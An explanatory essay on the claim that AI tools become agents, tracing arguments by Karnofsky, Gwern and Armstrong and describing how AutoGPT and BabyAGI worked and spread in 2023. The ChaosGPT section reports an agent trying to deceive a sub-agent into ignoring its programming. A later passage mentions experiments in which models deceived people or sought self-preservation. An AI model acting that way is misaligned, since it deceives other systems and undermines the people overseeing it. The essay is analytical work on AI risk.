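# AutoGPT, BabyAGI and the claim that AI tools become agents

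## What the tools-become-agents thesis claimed before 2023

The tools-become-agents thesis is the claim that people will turn AI systems built as tools into agents, because agents are more useful. In this debate, a tool is an AI system that gives information or proposals and leaves the acting to a person, while an agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. For example, a program that drafts a reply to an email is a tool, while one that reads the inbox, answers what it can and books the meetings is an agent.

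The distinction between tools and agents matters for AI safety because some writers proposed tools as the safer form of very capable AI. They argued that a system that only makes suggestions can do little harm as long as a person checks them. That protection does not last if users and companies turn tools into agents anyway. Writers on AI risk had argued about this since 2012. In spring 2023, hobbyists built programs such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI that let OpenAI's new model GPT-4 set and pursue its own subtasks, and people on both sides took the outcome as evidence. Proponents of the thesis had made several different claims, and how much the outcome could prove depends on which one is being tested.

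### One step of difference

The usual form of the distinction between tools and agents comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of a nonprofit that worked on making superhuman AI safe. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example of a tool. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. The user can take the route, change the settings or ignore the advice.

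Karnofsky then described tools and agents as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed body of data D. In the second step, an agent executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A would probably cause and which other actions scored well.

Karnofsky argued that a tool should be the default picture of advanced AI, because programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all existing software and leave the execution out. But the same separation lets a programmer turn a tool into an agent by executing the result instead of displaying it. Karnofsky allowed for some of this, saying that developers might let a tool skip particular human reviews of its data collection once those steps had proved reliable. Others had told him that people would build agents to outrun their rivals. He answered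 that the remedy would then be security measures against reckless developers, which doesn't rebut the prediction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the criticised institute, replied a month later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He pointed out that most software already acts without asking: a computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix and a trading program places orders within microseconds. He argued that programmers keep a person in the process when the person's advice is worth the interruption, and usually it isn't. He also doubted how much human checking achieves. If a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people cannot confirm for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted.

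### Language models, scaffolds and reinforcement learning

Karnofsky was thinking of a route planner. The tools of 2023 were language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text and adapted in chat products to answer requests. A language model takes in text and returns text. It can write a command to delete a file, but the file isn't deleted until someone runs the command.

A scaffold is ordinary program code around a language model. It provides prompts, memory and software tools such as web search, and carries out the actions the model chooses. The scaffold becomes an agent loop when it does this repeatedly. It sends the model the goal and a list of permitted actions, reads the reply, carries out the chosen action, adds the result to the text and asks for the next action. The loop runs until the system reaches the goal or, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds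 in its definition of an agent, until it exhausts its budget. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the scaffold has to resend whatever the next decision depends on. All of that must fit into the context window, the amount of text a language model can take into account at once.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues that a system can be highly agentic even if some of its components are not. Memory, software tools and contact with an environment give the system abilities that its separate parts lack.

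Reinforcement learning changes the model instead of the code around it. The model tries actions and receives scores, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. A model trained only to continue text has learned how people write about booking a flight. To teach it to book flights, reinforcement learning has it make many attempts and strengthens whatever it did before each success.

### Gwern's economic argument

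The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made the fullest case for the thesis in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) dates to 2016. The "want" in the title is figurative, since the pressure to turn tools into agents comes from users, firms and armies.

The economic argument starts from speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, holds that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate the total time. Suppose a person accounts for a share h of the time each decision takes, and the machine's part becomes s times faster. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

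1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

which can never exceed 1/h. Gwern's case is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay: however fast the program becomes, the pair can at most double their speed. The formula also shows why the temptation to remove the person grows. With h at one half and no improvement in the machine, removing the person doubles the speed. Once the machine's part runs ten times faster, removing the person makes the process eleven times faster than keeping them.

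Human error can also be a reason to let a program act alone. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later they mostly picked among its suggestions. According to Gwern, from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, even mistakes as simple as clicking on the wrong square. Chess suits the argument well because its rules are fixed and a program can judge positions better than any person. The example shows that human oversight can go from improving results to worsening them, but not how soon that happens in work where nobody can score the moves.

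Finally, Gwern argued that people accept advice as a substitute for the result they want. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to be at the destination. He concluded that people would systematically prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". He expected factors such as regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow adoption without removing the pressure to adopt agents.

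### Gwern's intelligence argument

Gwern's second argument was that agents would also be better at thinking. He offered what he called a trivial proof. An agent can always choose only to answer, as a tool does, so the best agent matches the best tool where acting doesn't help and beats it where acting does. He added that this requires the agent to have had enough data to learn when acting is useless, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

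The proof works because a learner gains by choosing what to learn from. Gwern cites a toy problem in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). For an error of one percent, that means about seven chosen examples instead of roughly a hundred random ones. Finding a cut-off point on a line by halving the interval each time works this way. His best-known case is AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind. It reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, then surpassed all human players by playing against itself.

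The AlphaGo case is directly relevant to acting, but Go has a clear winner and allows unlimited free practice games, and most office work lacks both. In many of his other examples, Gwern uses "action" in a much wider sense. He counts a network's choice of which parts of its input to concentrate on, and a search program's choice of settings for training another network. These techniques make systems more capable, but the resulting system can still be a tool in Karnofsky's sense if it only displays an answer. Gwern also conceded that agents of this kind are harder to build and can need far more computation to train.

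### Armstrong's short version

*Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014), published between these two essays, makes a much shorter argument that does not depend on a market. Armstrong imagined asking a very capable tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources its owner controls. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most effective of them. For almost any goal, then, the best plan the tool can find is to use itself as an agent with that goal. The plan need not say so explicitly. It might only arrange for people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends.

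A commenter objected that an instruction such as "do x and stop" would prevent this. A reply in the thread said that a tool told to stop after making its proposal could still propose its own conversion into an agent. The argument applies only to tools that search over plans in which they themselves are a resource, which a route planner does not do. Armstrong's version differs from what happened in 2023, when people turned models into agents without needing a model to suggest it.

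### Four claims and what would test them

The *attempt claim* holds that people will soon try to make any capable tool act on its own. Gwern's argument required only a few such people, and he expected them because preferences differ and "some will inevitably choose to use agents". Even opponents of the wider thesis could accept this claim. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that advanced AI could consist of many specialised services instead of one general agent, but according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), Drexler assumed that somebody would eventually build such an agent. An everyday example appears in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, where a system administrator described routinely writing programs that answer a question, then giving them the power to act once they answered reliably. The claim gains support if people build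 agent loops soon after a capable model becomes available, whether or not the loops work. It would count against the claim if nobody tried to automate a capable, freely accessible model for years.

The *preference claim* holds that users and firms will choose agents over tools unless the agents are considerably worse. Careful writers treated it as uncertain. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expected the usefulness of planning to push developers towards agents, but noted that specialised systems may need planning less, and that the mostly non-agentic systems of the time might indicate what the economy rewards. Later summaries can be less careful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the shift to "inexorable economic incentives" and omits Gwern's condition that the agents not be considerably worse.

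The condition becomes exact if one compares expected values. For a given task, the net value of using a system is

p × V − c − w × t − d

where p is the chance of success, V the value of a successful result, c the running cost, w the hourly cost of the person's time, t the hours the person spends, and d the expected damage from errors. The preference claim predicts that people will choose the agent when its net value is higher. The following numbers are invented. They describe a market summary worth $200 to a firm whose analyst costs $40 an hour.

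| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 95% | 80% |
| Expected value of the result | $190 | $160 |
| Running cost | $1 | $5 |
| Analyst's time | 2 hours, $80 | 15 minutes, $10 |
| Expected damage | $2 | $10 |
| Net value | $107 | $135 |

The agent fails four times as often but is still the better choice, because it saves $70 of the analyst's time. It stays ahead until its success rate drops below 66%. Other changes reverse the result sooner. If the analyst needs 90 minutes to check the agent's summary, the agent's net value falls to $85. If its errors cost ten times as much, it falls to $45.

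The supply of work matters too. In an eight-hour day, an analyst can finish four summaries with the tool, bringing in $428, or supervise the agent on thirty-two. If the firm has a use for thirty-two, even an agent that succeeds only 30% of the time brings in $1,120. What counts as "considerably worse" therefore depends on how scarce the person's time is, how long checking takes and what a mistake costs.

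The preference claim would gain support if people kept paying to use agents when they could as easily use a tool. Evidence against it would be people who have agents of higher net value but still approve every step. People dropping agents that work badly would not count against the claim, because it predicts that they will. But unless someone measures success, cost and damage separately from adoption, anyone can explain away a refusal to use agents by calling them considerably worse.

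The *training claim*, that systems trained by reinforcement learning to act will outperform systems that were not, comes from the intelligence argument. A fair test would compare versions of the same underlying model with and without such training, using the same scaffold and tasks. If the version without it does as well at equal cost, that counts against the claim. In a later addition, Gwern, impressed by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text, remarked that imitation is itself a form of reinforcement learning. If so, almost every language model already has the training in question, and no comparison could count against the claim. The claim can be tested only if reinforcement learning is defined more narrowly, as training in which the reward depends on what the system's own actions achieved.

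The *ease claim* is the further idea that a little code around a model is enough to make a useful agent. Gwern's essay does not contain it. His agents learn to act through reinforcement learning, and he expected them to be harder to build than tools. His closest remark, the one about GPT-3, concerns imitating agents in text, not completing tasks. The idea traces more naturally to Karnofsky's two-step programs, where changing a single instruction turns a tool into an agent. But in those programs, step one has already found the best action, whereas a language model in a loop has to find a good action dozens of times in a row, each time working from the results of its earlier choices.

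Readers still attached the ease claim to the thesis. A commenter on *AGI isn't just a technology*, a post that endorses Gwern's arguments, saw no reason why a language model should not become an agent given "a little bit of time and human effort", but added that the change need not come at once. Writing the loop is easy, though that does not make it useful. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer, compares writing simple agent loops to the first exercise in a programming course. The system administrator of 2012, however, had learned only through "long experience and many errors" to build automatic programs that did not wreck everything around them. Small scaffolds that reliably complete valuable tasks with an existing model would support the ease claim. If many different scaffolds fail with one model and a simple loop succeeds with a better-trained one, the ease claim is false, and the result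 also supports the training claim.

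## How AutoGPT and BabyAGI worked, and how fast they spread

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Within three weeks, two people working separately had published programs that let a language model set its own subtasks. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, published AutoGPT on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, shared a prototype on Twitter on 28 March and then released a pared-down version, BabyAGI. *BabyAGI*, an account of the project by the software company noze, dates the release to 3 April. That date is consistent with a note of 5 April in which Nakajima thanked other programmers for their patience, because they were already sending in more changes than he could review.

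According to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, Richards ran a company that applied video game techniques to other software, and Nakajima described himself as primarily an investor. Neither man worked at an AI laboratory. Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" that suggested business ideas and drafted marketing, and he wondered whether a program could do the whole job. A friend came up with the name BabyAGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability across most tasks, and Nakajima made clear that he did not think he had built one.

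OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, described the new model as hard to tell from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in casual conversation but more reliable on complex tasks. Programmers had to join a waiting list before they could call GPT-4 from their own code. AutoGPT therefore had a setting for people who only had GPT-3.5, and BabyAGI used GPT-3.5 by default. Some of the programs people called GPT-4 agents in spring 2023 ran on GPT-3.5, so their failures are weaker evidence about GPT-4 than they seem.

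### Earlier attempts

Programmers had tried to connect language models to computers before. *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest to translate English descriptions of tasks into Bash, a language for typing commands to a computer. The contest covered only translation. *Please*, a small program from the private test phase of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, also offered to run the command. If a user asked for all files larger than one megabyte, the program would display a suitable command and ask whether to execute it. *Please* was still a tool, because a person approved every action.

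The ReAct method, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed in 2022, added the loop. The model writes a thought about what to do before it names each action, according to *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations*, an April 2023 article by LangChain, which makes a popular library for building such programs.

AutoGPT and BabyAGI used the same basic cycle. *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (2023) groups them with ReAct, LangChain's own agents and OpenAI's plug-ins for ChatGPT. LangChain considered their goals new because they were more open-ended and took longer to pursue. Longer runs required new methods for planning and memory.

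### One cycle of AutoGPT

An AutoGPT user first gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. Richards's best-known example was Entrepreneur-GPT, whose role was to develop and run businesses. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) lists the agent's three goals: increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and develop and manage several businesses autonomously. Digital Trends describes a more modest example from the project's page, Chef-GPT, which had to find an upcoming event such as Easter, invent a recipe for it and save the recipe to a file.

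AutoGPT put the agent's name, role and goals at the top of a long standard prompt. A programmer who posts as stevenic reconstructed that prompt in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, and spent a night running it through GPT-4 by hand. The test agent was Story-GPT, and its only goal was to write a short story about flowers.

The prompt listed constraints after the goals. The model had to work without help from the user, and it had to save important information to files because its short-term memory held only about 4,000 words. The prompt then listed twenty commands that let the model search Google, question a web page, read, write and delete files, run a Python program, generate an image or send a tweet. The model could also start other GPT agents and exchange messages with them, do nothing, or declare the task complete. Further instructions required it to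 criticize itself constantly and use as few steps as possible, since every command cost money.

The last part of the prompt fixed the form of the reply. The model had to answer in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that ordinary programs can read. Story-GPT's first reply contained the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Text | The task is to write a short story about flowers |
| Reasoning | The user gave this task and presumably wants something original and coherent |
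| Plan | Seven steps, from researching flowers to tweeting the finished story |
| Criticism | Avoid plagiarism and clichés, and keep the story fairly simple |
| Speak | A short summary for the user |
| Command | Search Google for types of flowers and their meanings |

The scaffold acted only on the command. It read the command's name, found the matching function in its own code and ran it with the search terms the model had supplied. The other fields still influenced what happened, because a language model writes its reply piece by piece and each piece depends on the text before it. Reasoning written before the command can therefore improve the model's choice. The programmer found that removing the reasoning field caused problems, but was not convinced that the criticism field did anything.

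The search returned a list of roses and their meanings, such as white for innocence and yellow for jealousy. The scaffold saved this list and the model's reply to memory. It then built the next request from the standard prompt, material from memory, the recent conversation and a closing instruction to choose the next command.

In the second reply, the plan had six steps because the model had copied the old plan but left out the finished research step. AutoGPT kept no separate record of the plan, so the plan lasted only as long as the model kept rewriting it and the scaffold kept sending it back.

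The command in this second reply started another agent, called Idea Generator, to think of stories. Its instructions left out the meanings that the search had just found, and the new agent had no other way of learning them. The programmer fixed this by adding a field for passing on information. Later in the run, the model had ratings for eight story ideas and wrote a Python program to pick the highest. The command it chose passed the program to another model call instead of running it, so that call in effect had to guess the output. The programmer replaced this with a command for stating a choice. The same programmer also rewrote AutoGPT's prompt to remove all calls between agents, and estimated that this roughly halved the number of model calls. This was one person's experience with a few short tasks, but it suggests that some of AutoGPT's more impressive features used extra model calls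 without providing any new information.

### Memory by similarity

The scaffold could not keep resending everything that had happened, because the standard version of GPT-4 had a context window of 8,192 tokens. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 English words.

Suppose the standard prompt takes 1,500 tokens and each step adds a 500-token reply and a 100-token search result. By the twelfth request, the text is 8,100 tokens long, which leaves too little room for another reply. A single long web page could fill the context window much sooner.

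LangChain's earlier agents had passed the full list of steps to the model every time. For longer runs, AutoGPT searched its stored steps and retrieved the relevant ones. The search relied on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from pieces of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A common measure of the similarity between two embeddings a and b is

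(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists when one treats them as arrows in space. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With only two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

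AutoGPT kept these records in a file on the user's computer unless the user connected an outside database. According to *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a flaw in the early code put each reply into the next prompt twice, once from memory and once from the conversation history. The user paid for both copies, and both took up space in the context window.

### The approval step

By default, AutoGPT stopped after each reply and waited for the user, according to *Auto-GPT*, the project's introductory page from spring 2023. The user could approve the proposed command, approve a chosen number of commands in advance, type feedback or quit.

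A second setting, continuous mode, removed the approval step. The developers advised against using it, warning that the program might run forever or take actions the user would not have authorised.

By the definitions used here, AutoGPT was a tool by default and an agent in continuous mode. In 2012, Karnofsky had described tools and agents as programs that differ in a single step, and an AutoGPT user could switch from one to the other by adding one word to the command that started the program. Approving twenty commands at once fell between the two, since the user still set a limit but no longer saw each action before it happened.

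### BabyAGI's three calls

BabyAGI was much smaller. In *babyagi*, the introductory page of the project, Nakajima counted 140 lines, of which 105 were code and the rest comments or blanks. The user supplied an objective and, optionally, a first task. The program then repeated a cycle with three calls to the language model:

1. The scaffold took the first task from the list and sent it to the model with the objective and some context from earlier work. The model wrote a result, which the scaffold stored in Pinecone, a database that can search by similarity.
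2. In a second call, the model received the objective, the task it had just finished, the result and the current task list. It returned new tasks.
3. In a third call, the model put the whole list in a new order. The cycle then started again with whatever task was now at the top.

If the objective is to organise a dinner for forty people and the first task is to draw up a task list, the first call might produce a paragraph that mentions restaurants, a budget and dietary needs. The second call turns these into three tasks, and the third puts the budget first because the choice of restaurant depends on it. In the next cycle the model writes a budget, and the second call might use it to add a task, such as comparing restaurants below a certain price.

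The context for the first call came from a similarity search like AutoGPT's. The search returned only the names of earlier tasks, although Nakajima described it as retrieving their results. The version in LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, rebuilt with LangChain's library, also retrieves only names, from the five closest matches. In the dinner example, the context could show that someone had set a budget, but not the amount. Details from a result reached later steps only if the second call included them in the wording of a new task.

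LangChain considered the task list the most important difference between BabyAGI and other agents. AutoGPT and ReAct chose one action at a time, while BabyAGI planned several tasks ahead and revised the plan after each one. LangChain's developers had seen ordinary agents lose track of their objective after a few steps and thought a separate task list might help. They called this observation anecdotal and did not report a test.

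Nothing in the cycle made the program stop once it had reached the objective. If the model adds k new tasks for each one it completes, the list grows by k − 1 tasks per cycle. If it adds three each time, a list that starts with one task has 41 after twenty cycles. The list shrinks only if the model adds fewer than one new task per cycle on average.

The original BabyAGI also couldn't act on anything outside its own task list. It chose its own series of tasks, as an agent does, but Kahn reports that it did not execute its responses, and LangChain's guide says that it could "pretend to execute tasks". If asked to book a restaurant, it would write text about booking one. Other developers, including LangChain's, soon built versions that could search the web and take other actions.

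### What a run cost

OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens that GPT-4 read and $0.06 per 1,000 that it wrote. Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service* (2023) gives the same prices for customers of its cloud service. A run of 50 steps, each with 4,000 tokens in and 500 out, therefore cost:

- Input: 50 × 4,000 = 200,000 tokens, or $6.00
- Output: 50 × 500 = 25,000 tokens, or $1.50
- Total: $7.50, or 15 cents per step

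Input accounted for four-fifths of the cost, and most of it was repeated, because the scaffold sent the standard prompt and much of the history again at every step.

A run's $7.50 in model fees would pay for about eleven minutes of work by an analyst who costs $40 an hour, so a run that succeeded and saved an hour was cheap. If only one run in ten succeeded, each success cost $75 in model fees, or nearly two hours of the analyst's time, not counting the time to check the results. Approving the steps could cost more than the model did. At half a minute per approval, 50 steps take 25 minutes, or almost $17 of the analyst's time. Continuous mode avoided that expense but also removed the person who might have noticed that a run was going wrong, which is the trade-off from Gwern's economic argument.

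Costs were harder to predict when nobody was watching the program, because a loop that made no progress kept making paid requests. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that large accidental bills were the most immediate risk of these programs. AutoGPT's developers called it "quite expensive to run" and told users to set spending limits.

Prices later fell steeply for other models. The *GPT-4* page in OpenAI's current developer documentation still lists GPT-4 at its 2023 price, but it also lists the smaller GPT-4o mini at $0.15 per million input tokens. At that price, the input for the 50-step run costs three cents instead of six dollars.

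### How fast they spread

AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on GitHub on 21 April 2023, 22 days after its release, according to the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. It had more stars than the programming language Go and two widely used pieces of infrastructure software, Kubernetes and Node.js. BabyAGI had 12,000 stars at about the same time.

Other programmers quickly built on both projects. By mid-April, LangChain had added versions of AutoGPT and BabyAGI to its library, which let people swap in other language models and databases. Kahn reported on 15 April that many developers had made their own variants and that people were posting videos of agents searching for sales prospects, researching products, preparing podcasts or debugging software. In October, the company formed around AutoGPT announced $12 million in funding.

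A GitHub star is a public bookmark that anyone with an account can give with a click, without installing the program. Star counts therefore measure how many people found a project interesting enough to mark, but not how many ran it, how often it worked or whether anyone was still using it a month later.

Far fewer people contributed code to AutoGPT than starred it. The software index Ecosyste.ms counted 764 contributors when the project had 178,271 stars, or about one for every 233 stars. The number of contributors doesn't show how many people used AutoGPT either, since most people who use a program never change its code. In spring 2023, AutoGPT's developers had little evidence of business use. They warned that the program might do badly in complex commercial settings and asked anyone who found otherwise to share their results.

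The timing of the stars also suggests a burst of curiosity. AI Engineer's *AutoGPT*, a company profile from a conference organiser, puts the total at about 186,900 in August 2026. More than half arrived in the first 22 days, at an average of about 4,500 a day, compared with about 70 a day over the next forty months.

### ChaosGPT

About a week after AutoGPT's release, one user gave it the goal of destroying humanity. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the user assigned it the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The user also gave it the goals of dominating the world, spreading chaos, manipulating people and becoming immortal, ran it in continuous mode, and posted a video of the session.

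Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT first planned to find the most destructive weapons available. It searched Google and found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961. It then planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons.

ChaosGPT then started a second agent to research weapons, but that agent replied that it was concerned only with peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. When this failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google.

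By the time Vice reported on ChaosGPT, it had produced two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, concluded in its *AI Safety Newsletter #2* that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate dangerous weapons. The center was still concerned about programs like AutoGPT, because they reduced human oversight and a single malicious person could start them.

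ChaosGPT's goals came from its user, although it is sometimes described as an AI that turned against people. It shows how soon someone deliberately gave a publicly available agent a harmful goal and switched off the approval step. It is much weaker evidence of what a more capable agent would do, since AutoGPT's commands gave it little beyond web searches, files, code and a Twitter account.

### What became of the two projects

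AutoGPT's company hired most of the code's maintainers, and the project moved away from the single all-purpose agent. A later version of its introductory page, *AutoGPT*, presented the project as a toolkit for building and testing agents. The page included a public ranking led by another team's agent, evo.ninja, which had won a competition that AutoGPT organised.

By August 2026, according to AI Engineer, the main product was a platform for automating business workflows. Users describe what they want in plain English or connect blocks on a screen, each of which calls a model, contacts an outside service or applies a fixed rule. A dashboard shows costs and flags actions that need a person's attention. Much of the sequence is set before the run begins, and the model handles particular steps, whereas in the 2023 program it chose every command from a list. The company still offers the original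 program under the name AutoGPT Classic.

Nakajima moved the original BabyAGI to a separate archive in September 2024, according to the project's current introductory page on Ecosyste.ms. The main repository now holds a different experiment, a framework for storing and combining functions that an agent could use to extend itself. AI Agent Store's product listing *BabyAGI* recommends the framework to experienced developers who want to explore that idea, not as an autonomous worker ready for business use.

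## The case that the wave confirmed the thesis

Several writers on AI risk took the wave of programs like AutoGPT and BabyAGI as confirmation of the thesis that AI tools become agents. They were impressed by how soon people had tried to turn tools into agents and how little effort it had taken, though they did not think the programs worked well.

### The failure of "Plan A"

In *On AutoGPT* (April 2023), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the hope of keeping AI systems from being agents "Plan A". He was not sure it was technically possible, because a model that predicts human writing well has to learn a lot about how people pursue goals. But even a model without goals stays a tool only until someone wraps code around it, and AutoGPT had shown that people would. They would also try the worst instructions they could think of, as the user behind ChaosGPT did.

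This argument holds even if AutoGPT works badly. A plan that relies on everyone with access to a capable model choosing not to turn it into an agent fails as soon as a few people do, and those people can do the same with the next model. Mowshowitz was scathing about the results so far. Some users said that AutoGPT did market research faster than GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot, but most of the successes he found were things those products could already do with a little more steering. He also noticed that few people were boasting about results online.

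### Weak agents now or strong agents later

Mowshowitz nevertheless welcomed AutoGPT, because he wanted to avoid what he called an "agent overhang", which builds up if models become more capable while nobody turns them into agents. If people had built no agents until GPT-4's fourth successor, the first agents anyone had to deal with would have been very capable. When people turn each model into an agent as it appears, the first agents are clumsy and later ones improve in steps, which gives people a chance to see what goes wrong and correct it at each step.

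Mowshowitz suggested experiments to run in the meantime. Researchers could put an agent into an online game, tell it to collect as much gold as possible, and see whether it tried to take over the game. The test would work best in a game like Eve Online, where players can pay for extra accounts with in-game money. He also liked a proposal by the software entrepreneur Amjad Masad to test whether an agent could turn a profit on its own. He asked people to say in advance which results would worry them.

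The case for early agents assumes that people will eventually turn models into agents, whatever anyone does to stop them. If companies or governments could prevent it, the early experiments would only add risk. Mowshowitz considered it "clearly the case" that nobody could prevent it. The speed of the wave supports him for models that anyone can call from their own code, but the evidence is weaker for a model that a laboratory keeps to itself.

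Work on weak agents may also bring strong ones sooner. The prompts, memory systems and interfaces that hobbyists develop for one model can be reused with the next, and public excitement can draw money into the field. Mowshowitz expected many such improvements but did not estimate how much sooner strong agents would arrive because of them. If the difference is several years, the extra warning may not make up for the lost time.

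The argument also assumes that early agents use up the overhang, which they do only if they work. If GPT-4 failed when run in a loop because the model was too weak, no scaffold built in 2023 would have exposed what a better-trained model could do, and a sudden jump was still possible. Mowshowitz expected the tinkering to show quickly which tasks were hard for the model itself and which only needed a better scaffold.

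People also have to act on the warnings, and Mowshowitz's forecasts give little reason to expect that they will. He thought that testers of a GPT-5-level model would probably find behaviour that everyone involved had earlier called a reason not to release it, and that the developer would then announce some safeguards and release it anyway. If companies respond that way, the warnings from early agents will lead to few corrections.

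### Three days of work

Seth Herd, who works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had expected programmers to build loops of this kind. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (April 2023), he was surprised by how easy GPT-4 made useful multi-step planning. He said the first implementation took about three days and that GPT-4 wrote all of BabyAGI's code. Mowshowitz also reports that Nakajima had the idea and GPT-4 wrote the program. GPT-4 therefore did much of the programming needed to turn it from a tool into an agent.

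Herd concluded that improvements might also be easier than people had assumed, and he predicted an internet full of such programs within a year. He reasoned by analogy with human thought, since the loop let the model plan, check its progress and remember earlier steps, all of which he considered central to human intelligence. He admitted that the existing programs were limited and made many errors.

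An easy first version is weak evidence that improvements will be easy too. The scaffold took three days to write, but it left every difficult decision to the language model, so its short writing time is little guide to how hard it is to make those decisions reliable. Herd's observation supports the part of the ease claim about writing the loop, but leaves open whether the result is useful. He later wrote that progress had been slower than he expected.

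Herd also saw an advantage for safety. Programs like AutoGPT took their goals and wrote out their reasoning in English, so people could read what an agent was planning. He warned that this would not stop an agent from misreading its goal or losing track of it among its subgoals.

In May 2023, Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award in 2018, also cited the wave as evidence. He wrote in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that language models had little or no agency, but that people could turn them into goal-driven systems, "as shown with Auto-GPT". In his simplest disaster scenario, once a recipe for a dangerous AI system is public, a single person who wants to destroy humanity could follow it. Bengio also expected armies and companies to give their systems more autonomy because competition would reward it. AutoGPT supports his point about individuals but is not evidence about armies or companies, since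 neither had yet had to choose between a working agent and a working tool.

### Whether the model wants anything

In a later exchange under *AGI isn't just a technology*, a sceptic doubted that language models fitted the thesis. The sceptic had followed the argument since Karnofsky raised it and had come close to accepting it, but thought language models showed "a very surprising lack of agency" for their apparent intelligence. The sceptic knew of no theorist who had predicted that gap.

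Another commenter, apparently Gwern, replied that language models show "an enormous amount of agency". The commenter said that in June 2020 someone needed only a few weeks to connect OpenAI's models to a command line and try to make them autonomous. Developers then gave models access to the live internet, start-ups such as Adept set out to turn them into agents, and OpenAI added hundreds of plug-ins to ChatGPT. The commenter also pointed out that models write plans without being asked and can control robots without further training.

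The sceptic answered that the two of them might understand agency differently. In the sceptic's view, models will use the software tools people give them but have no discernible drive to change the world, and they "react to stimuli, then go silent again".

This exchange mixes two questions: whether a model has drives of its own, and whether people can make it pursue a goal. When AutoGPT ran with the goal of writing a story about flowers, the user supplied the goal and the scaffold repeated it in every request. The model needed no drive of its own to work on the story, and the work stopped if the user closed the program.

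In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues break agency down into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that a model that has only learned to predict text has no such preference, but that a scaffold can supply one by writing the agent's goals into each input. A commenter on *GPT as an intelligence forklift* similarly wrote that training on prediction mostly gives a model intelligence without agency, but that people can easily turn the model into an agent, as AutoGPT showed, and that competition pushes them to do so.

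The sceptic's observation is therefore no evidence against the thesis, which concerns what people do with tools. It does count against the idea that any sufficiently intelligent system develops goals that nobody gave it. Most of the reply does not address that idea, because people added the plug-ins, internet access and start-ups to the models. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) cite more recent evidence that is relevant to it: a growing number of experiments in which models deceived people or tried to preserve themselves.

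The reply also counted learning from human text as reinforcement learning, as Gwern's later addition to the essay had, and therefore called language models agents. By that standard, GPT-4 was already an agent before anyone built a program around it, so AutoGPT could not have shown that people turn tools into agents.

The two questions matter for safety in different ways. If an agent's goals come from its scaffold, a person can read them and stop the program, but if a model has drives of its own, they can distort its answers even when the model only gives advice.

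### What hobbyists could confirm

The wave strongly supports the attempt claim, which says that people will soon try to turn AI tools into agents. In both 2020 and 2023, people tried to make OpenAI's models autonomous within weeks.

But few people had disputed that claim, and Drexler and Karnofsky had both allowed for it. The result should change the mind of someone who was counting on universal restraint, and that was enough for Mowshowitz to reject Plan A. Karnofsky's more modest position was that tools could remain the normal form of advanced AI even if some people built agents, provided that most users and the most capable projects stayed with tools. Refuting that requires evidence for the preference claim.

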